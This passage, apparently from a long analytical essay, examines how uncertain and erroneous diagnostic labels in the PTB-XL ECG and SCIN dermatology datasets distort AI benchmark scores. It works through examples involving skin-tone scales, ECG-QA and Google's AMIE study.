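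A missed melanoma harms the patient even if the photograph was ambiguous, so if we forgive errors on the cases that divide doctors, we may forgive some of the most dangerous ones. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh provide some indirect evidence for this worry in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025). They compared the outlines that different people had drawn around the same growths in 2,394 magnified skin images. The average overlap was 0.753 for malignant growths and 0.791 for benign ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The difference is small, and drawing an outline isn't the same as making a diagnosis, but it suggests that cancers are somewhat harder to agree on.

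How much this counts against the reply depends on the scoring rule. Under a rule that accepts any diagnosis on any reader's list, System A would lose no marks for leaving out melanoma, because four dermatologists had listed haemangioma. It also lost none under the single label. It lost marks only when scored against the distribution, which still included the dermatologists' suspicions of cancer.

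Even so, a score of 0.70 seems generous for leaving out a cancer that five of six dermatologists had thought possible. It would be better to report missed dangerous conditions separately, but giving each case a single label can make that measure unreliable too. Researchers often sort conditions into low, medium and high risk and then measure accuracy on the high-risk cases. Labelled "haemangioma", this case would presumably count as low risk and be left out of the test meant to catch such misses. Stutz and colleagues found that most cases had some evidence for more than one risk level.

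A distribution of readers' diagnoses includes a disease only if at least one reader suspected it. If all six dermatologists had missed the melanoma, a system that also missed it would have received full marks under all of these rules.

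## What the datasets do not say about the patient

Doctors disagree partly because the datasets leave out information about the patient. Some cases can't be diagnosed from the record without symptoms and history. Nobody can check whether a system does worse for some groups of patients without demographic data. If a dataset doesn't include how a doctor arrived at a label, it is hard to know how much to trust the label.

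### Symptoms and earlier tracings in PTB-XL

A heart attack in progress and the scar of an old one can produce almost identical ten-second ECGs, with deep Q waves and a raised ST segment in the leads over the front of the heart. If the patient has had crushing chest pain for an hour and last year's tracing was normal, the cause is probably a heart attack in progress, and doctors would try to reopen the artery at once. If the patient feels well and last year's tracing looked the same, the cause is more likely to be an old scar where the damaged wall has begun to bulge (a ventricular aneurysm).

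PTB-XL has no column for symptoms, medical history or the reason for the tracing. It includes 104 tracings coded "ST-T changes compatible with ventricular aneurysm". A system that read one of these as a new heart attack might be making a mistake that one question to the patient would have prevented.

Earlier tracings are scarce too. In the original release, 16,758 patients (89%) have only one tracing. About 86% of the tracings in the dataset are a patient's first, so they have no earlier one for comparison. The rest can be compared with earlier tracings because Wagner and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy but kept the intervals between tracings. Even so, the usual scoring task gives a system only one tracing at a time.

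### What SCIN's contributors reported

SCIN has more context, because contributors could answer ten optional questions about themselves and the problem. Many left some of them blank:

| Question | No answer |
|---|---|
| Affected part of the body | 19% |
| Texture (raised, flat, flaky, fluid-filled) | 19% |
| How long the problem has lasted | 20% |
| Kind of problem (rash, acne, mole and so on) | 25% |
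| Skin symptoms, such as itching or pain | 25% |
| General symptoms, such as fever | 30% |
| Race or ethnicity | 47% |
| Sex at birth | 48% |
| Age | 49% |
| How the skin reacts to sun | 50% |

The list of skin symptoms has no "none of these" option, so a blank can mean that the contributor had none of them or that they skipped the question. A researcher who reads a blank as "no itching" will be wrong about some people who skipped it. The question about general symptoms avoids this problem by offering "no relevant symptoms".

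The form also left out questions a dermatologist would normally ask, such as those about medicines, allergies, and new soaps or plants. The dermatologists still labelled about 2% of the diagnosed cases (roughly 58) as drug eruptions and 10% (roughly 285) as contact dermatitis, a rash caused by something that touched the skin. Sometimes the photograph shows the cause, as when a rash has the outline of a watch strap. But a drug rash can look just like a viral one, and the dermatologists could not check whether the contributor was taking any drug.

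Even incomplete answers seem to have helped the dermatologists a little. Ward and colleagues found that confidence in the diagnosis rose with the number of questions answered, with a correlation of 0.15. The correlation with image sharpness was only 0.05, and with exposure it was close to zero.

A few facts about the patient may well be worth more than a sharper photograph, but all of these correlations are weak. Most of the photographs were already sharp, which left little room for sharpness to matter. The software that measured sharpness was built for ordinary pictures, and it counted the straight edges of the blocks covering tattoos and faces as sharp detail. Submissions with more answers were more likely to have three readers, which could have affected the confidence scores. Higher confidence also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since an extra fact can make a doctor surer of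 a wrong diagnosis.

### How context changes an AI system's score

Extra facts can also improve an AI system's answers without improving its reading of the image. Take an invented photograph of a scaly patch that really is ringworm. Suppose ringworm is twice as likely as eczema to produce this appearance, but eczema is four times as common among the patients who send in such pictures. The odds are then:

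ringworm : eczema = (1 × 2) : (4 × 1) = 2 : 4

The patient has ringworm, but the system gives it a probability of 33% and wrongly answers "eczema". Suppose the system is also told that the patient's kitten has bald, scaly patches. If ringworm is twice as common as eczema among people with such kittens, and the photograph also favors ringworm by 2 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 1. The system then correctly answers "ringworm", although its reading of the photograph hasn't changed.

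Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, measured how much this matters. Nature Communications published an expanded version in 2026. The preprint used 945 cases from a picture quiz run by the New England Journal of Medicine, each with an image, a question and five possible answers. Some questions only ask for the diagnosis, while others describe the patient at length. The researchers gave GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the image, the text or both:

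| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image and text | 63% |
| Text only | 48% |
| Image only | 37% |

The model scored 63%, while people who had taken the quiz with both image and text averaged 49%, and random guessing would score 20%. The higher score doesn't show that the model was better than people at reading medical images. It did worse than people when the text contained almost no information, and when the text was longest, it did just as well without the image. One question mentioned a rash under ultraviolet light, and the model answered "erythrasma" without seeing the image, because that infection is known for glowing under such light.

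The people did not score higher on cases with longer descriptions. They may still have used the text, since those cases may also have had harder pictures.

Misleading text greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The researchers took the 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague. Accuracy fell to 27%. Some drop was likely even without the suggestion, because the model's answers varied between runs and the researchers had picked only cases it got right. But the model chose the colleague's suggestion in 68% of cases and another wrong answer in only 5%, so the suggestion clearly caused most of the drop. A made-up patient story that pointed to the wrong disease reduced accuracy to 6.8%.

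These models are old, but newer work on chest X-rays has found the same problem. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems by covering the relevant part of the scan, covering an irrelevant part, or swapping in another patient's scan with the same label. A model that received only text came within 5.7 percentage points of the best system that also received images. Only systems that used the image reached the level of radiologists, so not every system has this fault, but an ordinary accuracy score can't show which ones do.

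One response would be to withhold all context, so that a system has to rely on the image. This measures image reading more cleanly, but probably understates how useful the system would be in a clinic, where a doctor nearly always knows why the patient came. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* (2026), a review of AI for eye care, cites several studies where diagnosis was substantially more accurate with full clinical information than with the image alone. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (2026), a systematic review, includes six studies that compared models using both text and images with models using only one. In all six, the models using both did better.

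It seems best to report all three scores, as Buckley and colleagues did. SCIN allows this for contributors who answered the questions. PTB-XL has no patient stories, so researchers who want them have to make them up, as Google did when it tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE. If a false story can mislead a model, a story written to fit the label can presumably help it reach the right answer.

### Groups of patients that nobody can check

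A good average can hide poor results for some patients. PTB-XL includes age and sex, so a researcher can compare results for men and women, but it has no column for race or ethnicity. To meet American privacy rules, it lists the age of everyone aged 90 or over as 300. A program that discards impossible ages would drop these patients without warning.

Height is recorded for only 31.98% of tracings and weight for 43.18%, mostly those from the early years of the collection. Body size matters because tissue between the heart and the electrodes weakens the signal. Doctors diagnose a thickened heart partly from high voltages, so they can miss it in a very heavy patient. An AI system might miss it for the same reason.

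PTB-XL can't show whether this happens in the heaviest patients. Some of the original heights were implausible, so Wagner and colleagues deleted the height of any patient whose body mass index came out above 40. This removed typing errors but also correct entries. For example, a patient who really was 160 cm tall and weighed 105 kg has an index of 41, so the dataset doesn't include their height.

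The PTB-XL recordings are also old, since they all come from one project that stopped recording in 1996. Doctors now reopen blocked arteries faster and more often than they did then, so today's heart attack survivors probably have smaller scars on average. A score on PTB-XL can't show how well a system recognises these smaller scars.

In SCIN, the privacy rules affect the rarest groups most. Ward and colleagues changed potentially identifying answers to "unknown" or merged them into a larger group when fewer than ten contributors shared the same combination of answers.

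### Skin tone is an uncertain label too

Many AI systems for skin disease have been less accurate on darker skin, so researchers want to know the skin tone in each photograph. They often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. Dermatologists developed it to judge how easily a patient burns, for example before ultraviolet treatment, rather than to measure skin colour.

SCIN has two versions of it. About half of the contributors described how their own skin burns and tans, and dermatologists estimated the type from the photographs:

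| Fitzpatrick type | Contributors' own answers | Dermatologists' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| I (always burns) | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| II | 24.9% | 40.2% |
| III | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| IV | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| V | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| VI (never burns) | 6.6% | 0.6% |

Skin types V and VI make up 16% of the people in one column and 6% in the other. Part of the gap may come from who chose to answer. But both columns could be correct, because someone with light brown skin can truthfully say that it never burns. A researcher's "accuracy on dark skin" could therefore describe quite different people depending on the column used.

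SCIN also uses the Monk scale, a set of ten colour swatches, and ratings on this scale differed with the raters' location. For the same images, raters in India put about 15% of cases in the six darkest tones, compared with about 8% for raters in the United States. The raters in India also used the lightest tone more than twice as often.

*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared skin-type estimates from three dermatologists, two crowdsourcing methods and an algorithm on 460 images. On the main set of 320 textbook images, the crowds' estimates correlated with each dermatologist's about as well as the dermatologists' correlated with one another. The algorithm did significantly worse. The crowds were less reliable on images where their members disagreed a lot, which made up about 9% of the Fitzpatrick17k dataset.

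The algorithm calculates an angle from the colour of the pixels:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b is how yellow the colour is. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45 degrees. If a dim room lowers L to 55, the angle falls to 18 degrees and the same person appears to have much darker skin.

These comparisons can show that people agree about a photograph, but not that they are right about the patient. For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, spread almost evenly across the six Fitzpatrick types. They measured each person's skin colour in person with a colorimeter, a device held against the skin. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

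| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Repeated colorimeter readings | 0.98 |
| Two raters in the room, Monk scale | 0.75 |
| One rater in the room and later from whole-body photographs, Monk scale | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| Crowd's estimate from magnified images and the type assigned in the clinic, Fitzpatrick scale | 0.66 |
| Angle calculated from magnified images and from the colorimeter | 0.00 to 0.19 |

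The crowd's 0.66 makes it look more accurate than it was, because that measure gives partial credit for near misses. The crowd chose exactly the right type for only 55.8% of the growths. It did best at the ends of the scale, with 80% for type VI, and worst for type IV, with 36%. Most SCIN contributors are in the middle of the scale, so a crowd might do worse on SCIN, although its ordinary photographs show more skin than a magnified image does, which might help.

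People who rate skin tone can be consistent and still be biased. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (2025), three people rated 810 facial images of 90 hospital patients, three times each. Each rater mostly repeated their own earlier ratings, but they agreed only moderately or poorly with one another. Compared with how patients described their own skin, the raters also tended to rate dark skin as lighter and light skin as darker.

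Errors like these can hide a real difference in accuracy between groups. Suppose a system is right for 80% of 100 light-skinned patients and 60% of 100 dark-skinned patients, and the raters assign 20 patients from each group to the other. If the misassigned patients are typical of their true groups, the measured accuracies are 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

The choice of skin-tone scale also matters. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma detector on 587 growths that they assumed were harmless because a dermatologist had just examined the patients. Its risk scores differed more between distant tones on the Monk scale than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and they were higher on average for Monk tones 8 and 9. Only 38 images had those tones, so this is only a reason to investigate further. Others can do that with the images and ratings, which are public in Memorial Sloan Kettering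 Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*.

### What the labelling doctor knew

PTB-XL's flags for human validation are incomplete, and the dataset does not record what the cardiologist knew about the patient. A diagnosis of "old inferior infarction" would get the same code whether the cardiologist had seen the patient's tracing from the previous year or inferred the infarction from the shape of the waves.

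Suppose an AI system disagrees with the label and finds no infarction on such a tracing. If the cardiologist had seen the earlier tracing, the label rests on better evidence than the system received, and the system is probably wrong. If the cardiologist had only the ten seconds of voltage, the two are different readings of the same evidence. The original reports in the dataset may sometimes contain a clue about what the cardiologist saw, but outsiders can't ask the cardiologists because codes have replaced their names.

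SCIN is better in this respect because researchers can see roughly what information the dermatologists had. A label of "drug eruption" is less trustworthy on a case that reports neither symptoms nor duration than on one that reports both, and anyone who scores a system on SCIN can separate these cases.

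## What faulty labels do to a measured accuracy

A wrong label can cause a system's correct answer to be marked wrong, or its wrong answer to be marked correct. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the system tends to be wrong about the same records.

### When the mistakes are unrelated

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a tracing shows atrial fibrillation. Let a be the system's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose also that the system errs just as often on wrongly labelled tracings as on the rest. Its answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question must be the same. The chance that a label is wrong is 1 − (1 − e), which is just e, so:

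measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)(1 − (1 − e)) = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the system is 95% accurate and 5% of the labels are wrong, 10,000 tracings divide up like this:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,025 | 475 |
| System wrong | 475 | 25 |

The system matches the label on 9,050 tracings (9,025 + 25), so it scores 90.5%. It loses credit for 475 correct answers where the label is wrong, and gains credit for 25 mistakes that match a wrong label. A perfect system would score 95% against these labels.

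Unrelated errors also shrink the gap between two systems, multiplying it by 1 − 2e, but they don't reverse the order. With 5% of labels wrong, systems that are truly 95% and 93% accurate would score 90.5% and 88.7% on average. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well language models write efficient code, provides some evidence that rankings can stay largely the same despite a lot of random error. It reports very few changes of order even with about 15% of the labels corrupted, and notes that every model is scored against the same wrong labels.

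If we knew e, we could reverse the formula and recover the true accuracy: (0.905 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.95. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two more general versions of this correction, both of which need the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity. Nobody has measured these for PTB-XL or SCIN, and the existing estimates of label error cover only PTB-XL's rhythm labels.

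The assumption that errors are unrelated is also doubtful. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* distinguishes random errors, which a tired annotator might make, from errors that follow from an annotator's bias or misunderstanding of a category. A system can learn a cardiologist's habit of mislabeling one rhythm as another, though it can't predict errors caused by tiredness.

### When the system repeats the labellers' mistakes

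Suppose system A is the one above, and system B is truly 90% accurate but repeats every label error. On the same 10,000 tracings, B makes 1,000 mistakes, including 500 that match the 500 wrong labels.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Correct answers that match the label | 9,025 | 9,000 |
| Wrong answers that match the label | 25 | 500 |
| Measured accuracy | 90.5% | 95% |

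B is wrong about twice as many patients as A, but it scores 4.5 points higher. The measured accuracy of any system is a − e + 2s, where s is the share of records on which the system and the label are both wrong. By this formula, B overtakes A once it repeats more than 275 of the 500 label errors, or 55%.

This can easily happen when the training and test labels come from the same source. All ten folds of PTB-XL contain reports from the same project, which the same team converted into codes by the same rules. If some reports consistently described atrial flutter as fibrillation, a network would learn the error from folds one to eight and be marked correct for repeating it in fold ten. Similarly, a system trained on part of SCIN and tested on the rest would learn the preferences of the same ten dermatologists whose labels it is tested against. A general-purpose model that has never seen SCIN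 has less opportunity to learn these preferences, although the medical texts it was trained on may contain some of them.

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) showed how large the effect can be. The researchers took 804 magnified images of melanomas and ordinary moles, all with biopsy results, and collected opinions from an average of 21 dermatologists per image. They trained one set of networks on the dermatologists' majority opinion and another on the biopsy results, then tested both sets against both kinds of label.

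| Training labels | Accuracy against dermatologists' labels | Accuracy against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

With the dermatologists' labels as the answer key, the networks that were worse at recognising melanoma came out more than ten points ahead.

The dermatologists' majority was wrong on 134 of the 384 test images, or 35%. By the formula above, the networks trained on dermatologists' labels must have repeated about 65% of those errors. Even the networks trained on biopsy results repeated about 37%, presumably because some melanomas are hard for both people and networks to classify correctly. Taking training labels from a different source therefore reduces these shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

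The experiment used one type of network and a small set of images. All the growths had looked worrying enough to biopsy, so the dermatologists made far more mistakes than they would on everyday cases. The distortion in PTB-XL or SCIN is probably much smaller, but it could still exceed the one or two points that often separate competing systems.

Evaluations of ordinary medical tests have the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the reference test detects only half of all typhoid cases. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests miss cases independently. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test's measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

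### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Neural networks can often learn well from noisy training labels, and researchers sometimes cite this to defend an imperfect dataset. Suppose 20% of the labels in a training set are flipped at random. Among a thousand similar tracings of fibrillation, about 800 still have the right label, so a network that learns the most common answer learns the correct one. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves that if every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to predict the true ones as well as possible, given enough data.

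Label errors don't average out in a test set, because the scoring program compares each answer with its own label. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95% whether the test contains a thousand tracings or a million.

In noise-injection studies, researchers corrupt labels on purpose. In their master's thesis, *Mitigating label noise in ECG data*, Manouras and Pediaditis (2025) added errors to two ECG datasets, PTB-XL and CODE15%, at rates of 20% and 40%. They then compared ordinary training with three methods designed to handle label noise. The best method, self-learning, improved the AUROC by 8–12% on PTB-XL and by 4–8% on CODE15%. But it brought no improvement on data from Akershus University Hospital in Norway, where the errors were real and their extent unknown.

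Manouras and Pediaditis conclude that the method's success depends strongly on the dataset. The real errors may have been rarer or more systematic than the artificial ones. It is also possible that the hospital's test labels contained the same errors as its training labels. A network that had learned to ignore those errors would then have been marked wrong for correct answers, which could have hidden a real improvement.

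*Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images* reports that networks classifying microscope slides tolerated about 10% wrong training labels on a yes/no task and about 20% on tasks with more categories. These figures sometimes justify training on cheaper, less accurate labels, but not testing on them.

### Rare conditions

Even a small rate of label error can greatly lower a system's measured sensitivity for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records show the disease, and the labellers mark all of these correctly but also mark 1% of the 9,900 healthy records as positive. The dataset then labels 199 records as positive, 99 of them wrongly. A perfect system flags only the 100 true cases, so its measured sensitivity is 100/199, or about 50%.

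Its overall accuracy still looks excellent, at 99%, because nearly all of the records are healthy and correctly labelled. Its AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.75, if the 99 mislabelled records get the same sort of scores as other healthy ones. The damage depends heavily on how common the disease is:

| Share of patients with the disease | Measured sensitivity of a perfect system |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
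| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Labelling a sick patient as healthy does much less harm to measured sensitivity. If the labellers miss one of the 100 patients, the system still finds all 99 labelled cases, and its correct detection of the missed patient is counted as a false alarm.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that an imperfect reference standard distorts sensitivity most when a disease is rare, and specificity most when it is common. Measures that combine the two are also affected. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* finds that a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% can score close to zero on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular measure, if the reference standard is imperfect and one class is very rare.

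Atrial flutter in PTB-XL may be a real example, though here the main problem seems to be missing labels. The dataset has only 73 flutter labels, and Doggart and colleagues' review of suspicious tracings raised the count by 88. If those 88 are spread evenly over the ten folds, the test fold contains about nine unlabelled flutters and seven labelled ones. The number of unlabelled flutters could be lower, because the test fold contains only human-validated records.

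A perfect flutter detector would then flag 16 tracings but get credit for only seven, because the other nine are missing the flutter label. Its precision, the share of flagged tracings that count as correct, would be 44%, but its AUROC would hardly change, because those nine are a tiny fraction of the roughly 2,100 tracings in the rhythm test.

### Rankings that depend on a few tracings

Rare labels are unreliable even when all of them are correct. *Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, February 2026) argues that researchers need to change how they evaluate ECG models. The paper covers pre-trained encoders, which are networks that learn from a large collection of ECGs to turn a tracing into a list of numbers. Other researchers can then use those numbers to predict particular diagnoses.

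They surveyed 28 papers that introduced such encoders, and 23 of these reported results on PTB-XL. The main result in 25 papers was a macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each label, which Wagner and colleagues recommend. Ten papers gave no results for individual labels, and 12 gave no confidence intervals for their main results.

This average gives full weight even to labels with almost no test cases. In PTB-XL's test fold, seven tracings are labeled atrial flutter and two are labeled paroxysmal supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts and stops suddenly. Thirteen labels have fewer than ten test cases each.

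Berger and colleagues tested five published encoders on six groups of tasks. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output for each label. They also tested an untrained encoder with random weights. On PTB-XL's five superclasses, the untrained encoder scored 0.861, higher than two of the published encoders (0.821 and 0.824) but lower than the best (0.909). Other random encoders with a similar network design did about as well, but those with a different design averaged only 0.76.

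They then removed the four labels with fewer than ten test cases from PTB-XL's 19 form labels:

| Encoder | All 19 labels | 15 labels with at least ten test cases |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| KED | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.855 |
| Random weights | 0.756 | 0.754 |

MERL drops from first place to third. The confidence intervals of the top three overlap in both columns, so neither ranking is well established. But researchers who published only the first column could have announced MERL as the new leader.

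Berger and colleagues propose four rules for reporting results:

1. Treat the macro-average as a rough summary, and give the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve for each label.
2. Give confidence intervals, calculated by rescoring the system on many random resamples of the test set.
3. Compare two systems on the same test cases before claiming that one is better.
4. Leave out labels with too few test cases.

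They also want researchers to compare every new encoder with a random one, and to test on outcomes that don't come from reading the ECG, such as heart failure within a year. Some of these outcomes can't be predicted perfectly from an ECG, but they argue that a benchmark can be useful even if nobody gets close to a perfect score.

The rules seem sensible, and most are easy to follow. But the fourth drops conditions with few test cases. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome has only eight, so a system could miss all of them without lowering its score. It would be better to list such conditions as untested than to leave them out without saying so.

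The confidence intervals can also understate the uncertainty. One form label has only one positive case in the test set, and KED's interval for it is narrow, from 0.956 to 0.977, because every resample that includes a positive case includes the same one. The interval therefore doesn't measure how KED's result would change with a different patient. Resampling also doesn't account for label errors, since a wrong label stays wrong in every resample.

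### How far one wrong label moves the score

Suppose a system recognises all 12 rhythms perfectly, but one of the seven test tracings labelled as flutter doesn't show flutter. The system gives that tracing a low flutter score, around the middle of the scores for tracings without the label. Its AUROC for flutter then falls from 1 to (6 + 0.5) / 7, or 0.929.

| Rhythm | Labelled test cases | AUROC after one wrong label | Fall in the 12-label average |
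|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxysmal supraventricular tachycardia | 2 | 0.750 | 0.021 |
| Atrial flutter | 7 | 0.929 | 0.006 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 152 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |

*Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the published rhythm scores of 11 systems. Three tie for first place at 0.975, and the seventh scores 0.957. One wrong tachycardia label could therefore lower a system's score by more than the 0.018 gap between first and seventh place.

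A labelling error wouldn't necessarily lower every system's score by the same amount. A system that had learned to make the same mistake would keep its full score for that rhythm, and would rise in the ranking as more accurate systems fell. Nobody has shown that either of the two tachycardia labels is wrong, but a cardiologist could check both in a few minutes, and all seven flutter labels in not much longer. That would be worth doing before anyone draws conclusions from differences in the third decimal place.

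### ECG-QA and repeated faults

Adding test questions doesn't help if they all depend on the same labels. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) turned PTB-XL into *ECG-QA*, a question-answering test for AI systems. They selected 16,054 tracings that had a report and were marked as human-validated, and set aside those from about a fifth of the patients for testing. They wrote 70 question templates and filled in the blanks from PTB-XL's codes and other metadata. For example, "Does this ECG show symptoms of ...?" becomes a question about conduction disturbance, and the answer is "yes" if the record has that label.

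The test set has 82,146 questions. Of these, 41,093 concern a single ECG and require a yes or no, a choice between two findings, or a full list. The rest compare two ECGs.

Suppose a tracing of atrial flutter is labelled "atrial fibrillation". A system that reads it correctly could lose marks on four questions: whether the tracing shows fibrillation, whether it shows flutter, which of the two it shows, and what abnormalities it shows in total. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for that last question unless the whole list is right. The error can also make the expected answer wrong when a question compares the tracing with another. If 5% of tracings have the relevant label wrong, nearly 10% of the pairs in such comparisons include at least one wrong label.

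Not every error produces all of these questions, because Oh and colleagues drew tracings at random for each one. But for each yes/no question, their program selects up to 20 positive test cases, using all of them if there are fewer than 20. The test set probably has no more than about 15 tracings with the flutter label, so the same few must appear repeatedly.

The 41,093 single-ECG questions come from about 3,200 tracings, or roughly 13 questions per tracing. If the questions were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. If a system tended to get all the questions about a tracing right or all of them wrong, the margin would be closer to 1.7 points. The true margin is probably in between.

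The conversion also turns doubtful labels into a fixed correct answer, "not sure". This is the correct answer to a yes/no question about a diagnosis if PTB-XL's likelihood value is 15, 35, 50 or 80. A value of 100 counts as certain, and so does 0, which means that no value was given. For infarction, the correct answer is "yes" if a cardiologist in the 1990s wrote "consistent with" in the report, but "not sure" if the cardiologist wrote "probably". A system given only the tracing has to guess the wording.

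Some of the other answers come from software rather than cardiologists. Oh and colleagues used software to measure intervals such as the PR interval, and 12,520 of the test questions depend on these measurements. To find out which leads showed an abnormality, they machine-translated the reports into English and searched them for set phrases. About 60% of the questions mention a lead, according to *Q-Heart* (2025), so this method matters for a large part of the test.

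Oh and colleagues warn that a score of 100% is unlikely to be attainable. They estimated the highest attainable score by training conventional ECG classifiers on the same material, and the best combination answered 85.4% of yes/no questions correctly, averaged over the different findings. That figure measures how well those classifiers could predict the labels, so a better network could exceed it, partly by learning more of the labellers' mistakes. Giving the most common answer to every yes/no question about a single ECG scores 67.7%, so a system that scores 75% is only 7.3 percentage points above that baseline.

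The name "ECG-QA" can also refer to a different dataset, and scores on the two are not comparable. *Information-theoretic Multimodal Representation Learning for Electrocardiogram Signals* (2026) uses the name for a set with 375 test questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers from existing labels and reports, and experts then reviewed them.

### When "better than doctors" means closer to the labellers

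Suppose system A in the earlier example is a visiting cardiologist. System B, the AI, still scores 95% to the cardiologist's 90.5%, so a newspaper could report that the AI had beaten the cardiologist even though the AI made twice as many mistakes.

Even if every PTB-XL label were defensible, a visiting cardiologist would be at a disadvantage against a network trained on folds one to eight. Those folds contain more than 17,000 examples of how this project reported ECGs. From them the network can learn, for instance, how often a harmless conduction delay gets its own code alongside "normal ECG". The cardiologist has seen none of these examples and may report ECGs differently, so the network could score higher without reading the tracings any better.

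Hekler and colleagues trained networks to tell moles from melanomas, using dermatologists' opinions as the labels. Judged by biopsy results, these networks were right on 64.2% of the test images, slightly below the 65.1% for the dermatologists' majority vote. The networks had learned to reproduce the dermatologists' judgments, including many of their mistakes.

The networks trained on biopsies scored 73.8% against the biopsies, almost nine points more than the dermatologists. That is much better evidence of an advantage, because the answers came from tissue that neither the networks nor the dermatologists had seen. But it applies only to diagnosis from a single image of a growth suspicious enough to remove, when the dermatologist can't examine the patient or ask whether the mole has changed.

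## A study that used both datasets: Google's multimodal AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot from Google that interviews a patient by text, then lists possible diagnoses and suggests what to do next. *AMIE gains vision* (Saab and Freyberg, 2025) announced a version that can also interpret images the patient sends. The study of this version appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and in Nature Medicine in May 2026. Its main finding was that AMIE diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than primary care physicians did. Two-thirds of those simulated patients were based on data from SCIN and PTB-XL.

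### The simulated consultations

The researchers adapted a common exam for medical students, in which actors play patients. Twenty actors in India and Canada took part in 210 text chats. For each of the 105 scenarios, the same actor chatted once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actor had a skin photograph from SCIN to send in 35 scenarios, an ECG from PTB-XL in 35, and a medical document, such as a blood test, in 35. Specialists in internal medicine had made up the documents.

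AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models. During a chat, the model updates a summary of the patient, a list of gaps in its information and a provisional list of diagnoses. It uses the gaps to choose the next question. In one chat, a patient described itchy red spots in a line on her hands. Scabies was already at the top of AMIE's provisional list, but the cause of the spots was still listed as a gap, so AMIE asked for a photograph.

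After each chat, AMIE or the physician submitted between three and ten diagnoses in order of likelihood. A language model compared these diagnoses with the correct answer to calculate top-k accuracy. Three specialists in the relevant field also rated each consultation.

### How the researchers chose the cases

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases. For skin, they picked a range of conditions, including melanoma and two other skin cancers, and for each one used the case in which the dermatologists were least confident. They kept SCIN's original condition as the correct answer. Dermatologists then wrote a patient's story to fit the photographs and whatever the contributor had reported.

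For ECGs, the AMIE researchers sorted the tracings into six groups, such as infarction, arrhythmia and normal, and chose the tracings with the lowest confidence in the findings. They say "the model in" Wagner and colleagues' paper estimated this confidence, which could mean the likelihood values or the neural networks in the separate benchmark study. If they used the likelihood values, their choice of arrhythmias must have been close to arbitrary, because rhythm codes don't have likelihood values.

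Cardiologists wrote the ECG scenarios and gave each a diagnosis consistent with the finding. The ECG answers are therefore somewhat more reliable than the skin answers, because a cardiologist who noticed a plainly wrong label could write a scenario that fitted the tracing instead. The dermatologists had to keep SCIN's condition even if they doubted it.

The researchers wanted scenarios in which neither the image nor the patient's history was enough on its own for a confident diagnosis. This is a sensible aim for testing a chatbot that is supposed to combine the two, because the conversation adds nothing if a photograph shows obvious acne.

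But a case can be hard because its label is wrong. Suppose 5% of SCIN's labels are wrong overall, but 25% are wrong among the cases the dermatologists were least sure about. A random sample of 35 cases would have about two wrong labels, while 35 of the least certain cases would have about nine. Nobody knows the real figures, but selecting hard cases makes the answer key less reliable unless the dermatologists' confidence is almost unrelated to their accuracy.

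The cancer cases are the most worrying. Someone diagnosed the study's melanoma case without a biopsy, and with less confidence than in similar cases. If the growth was a harmless mole, a physician who said so would have lost credit.

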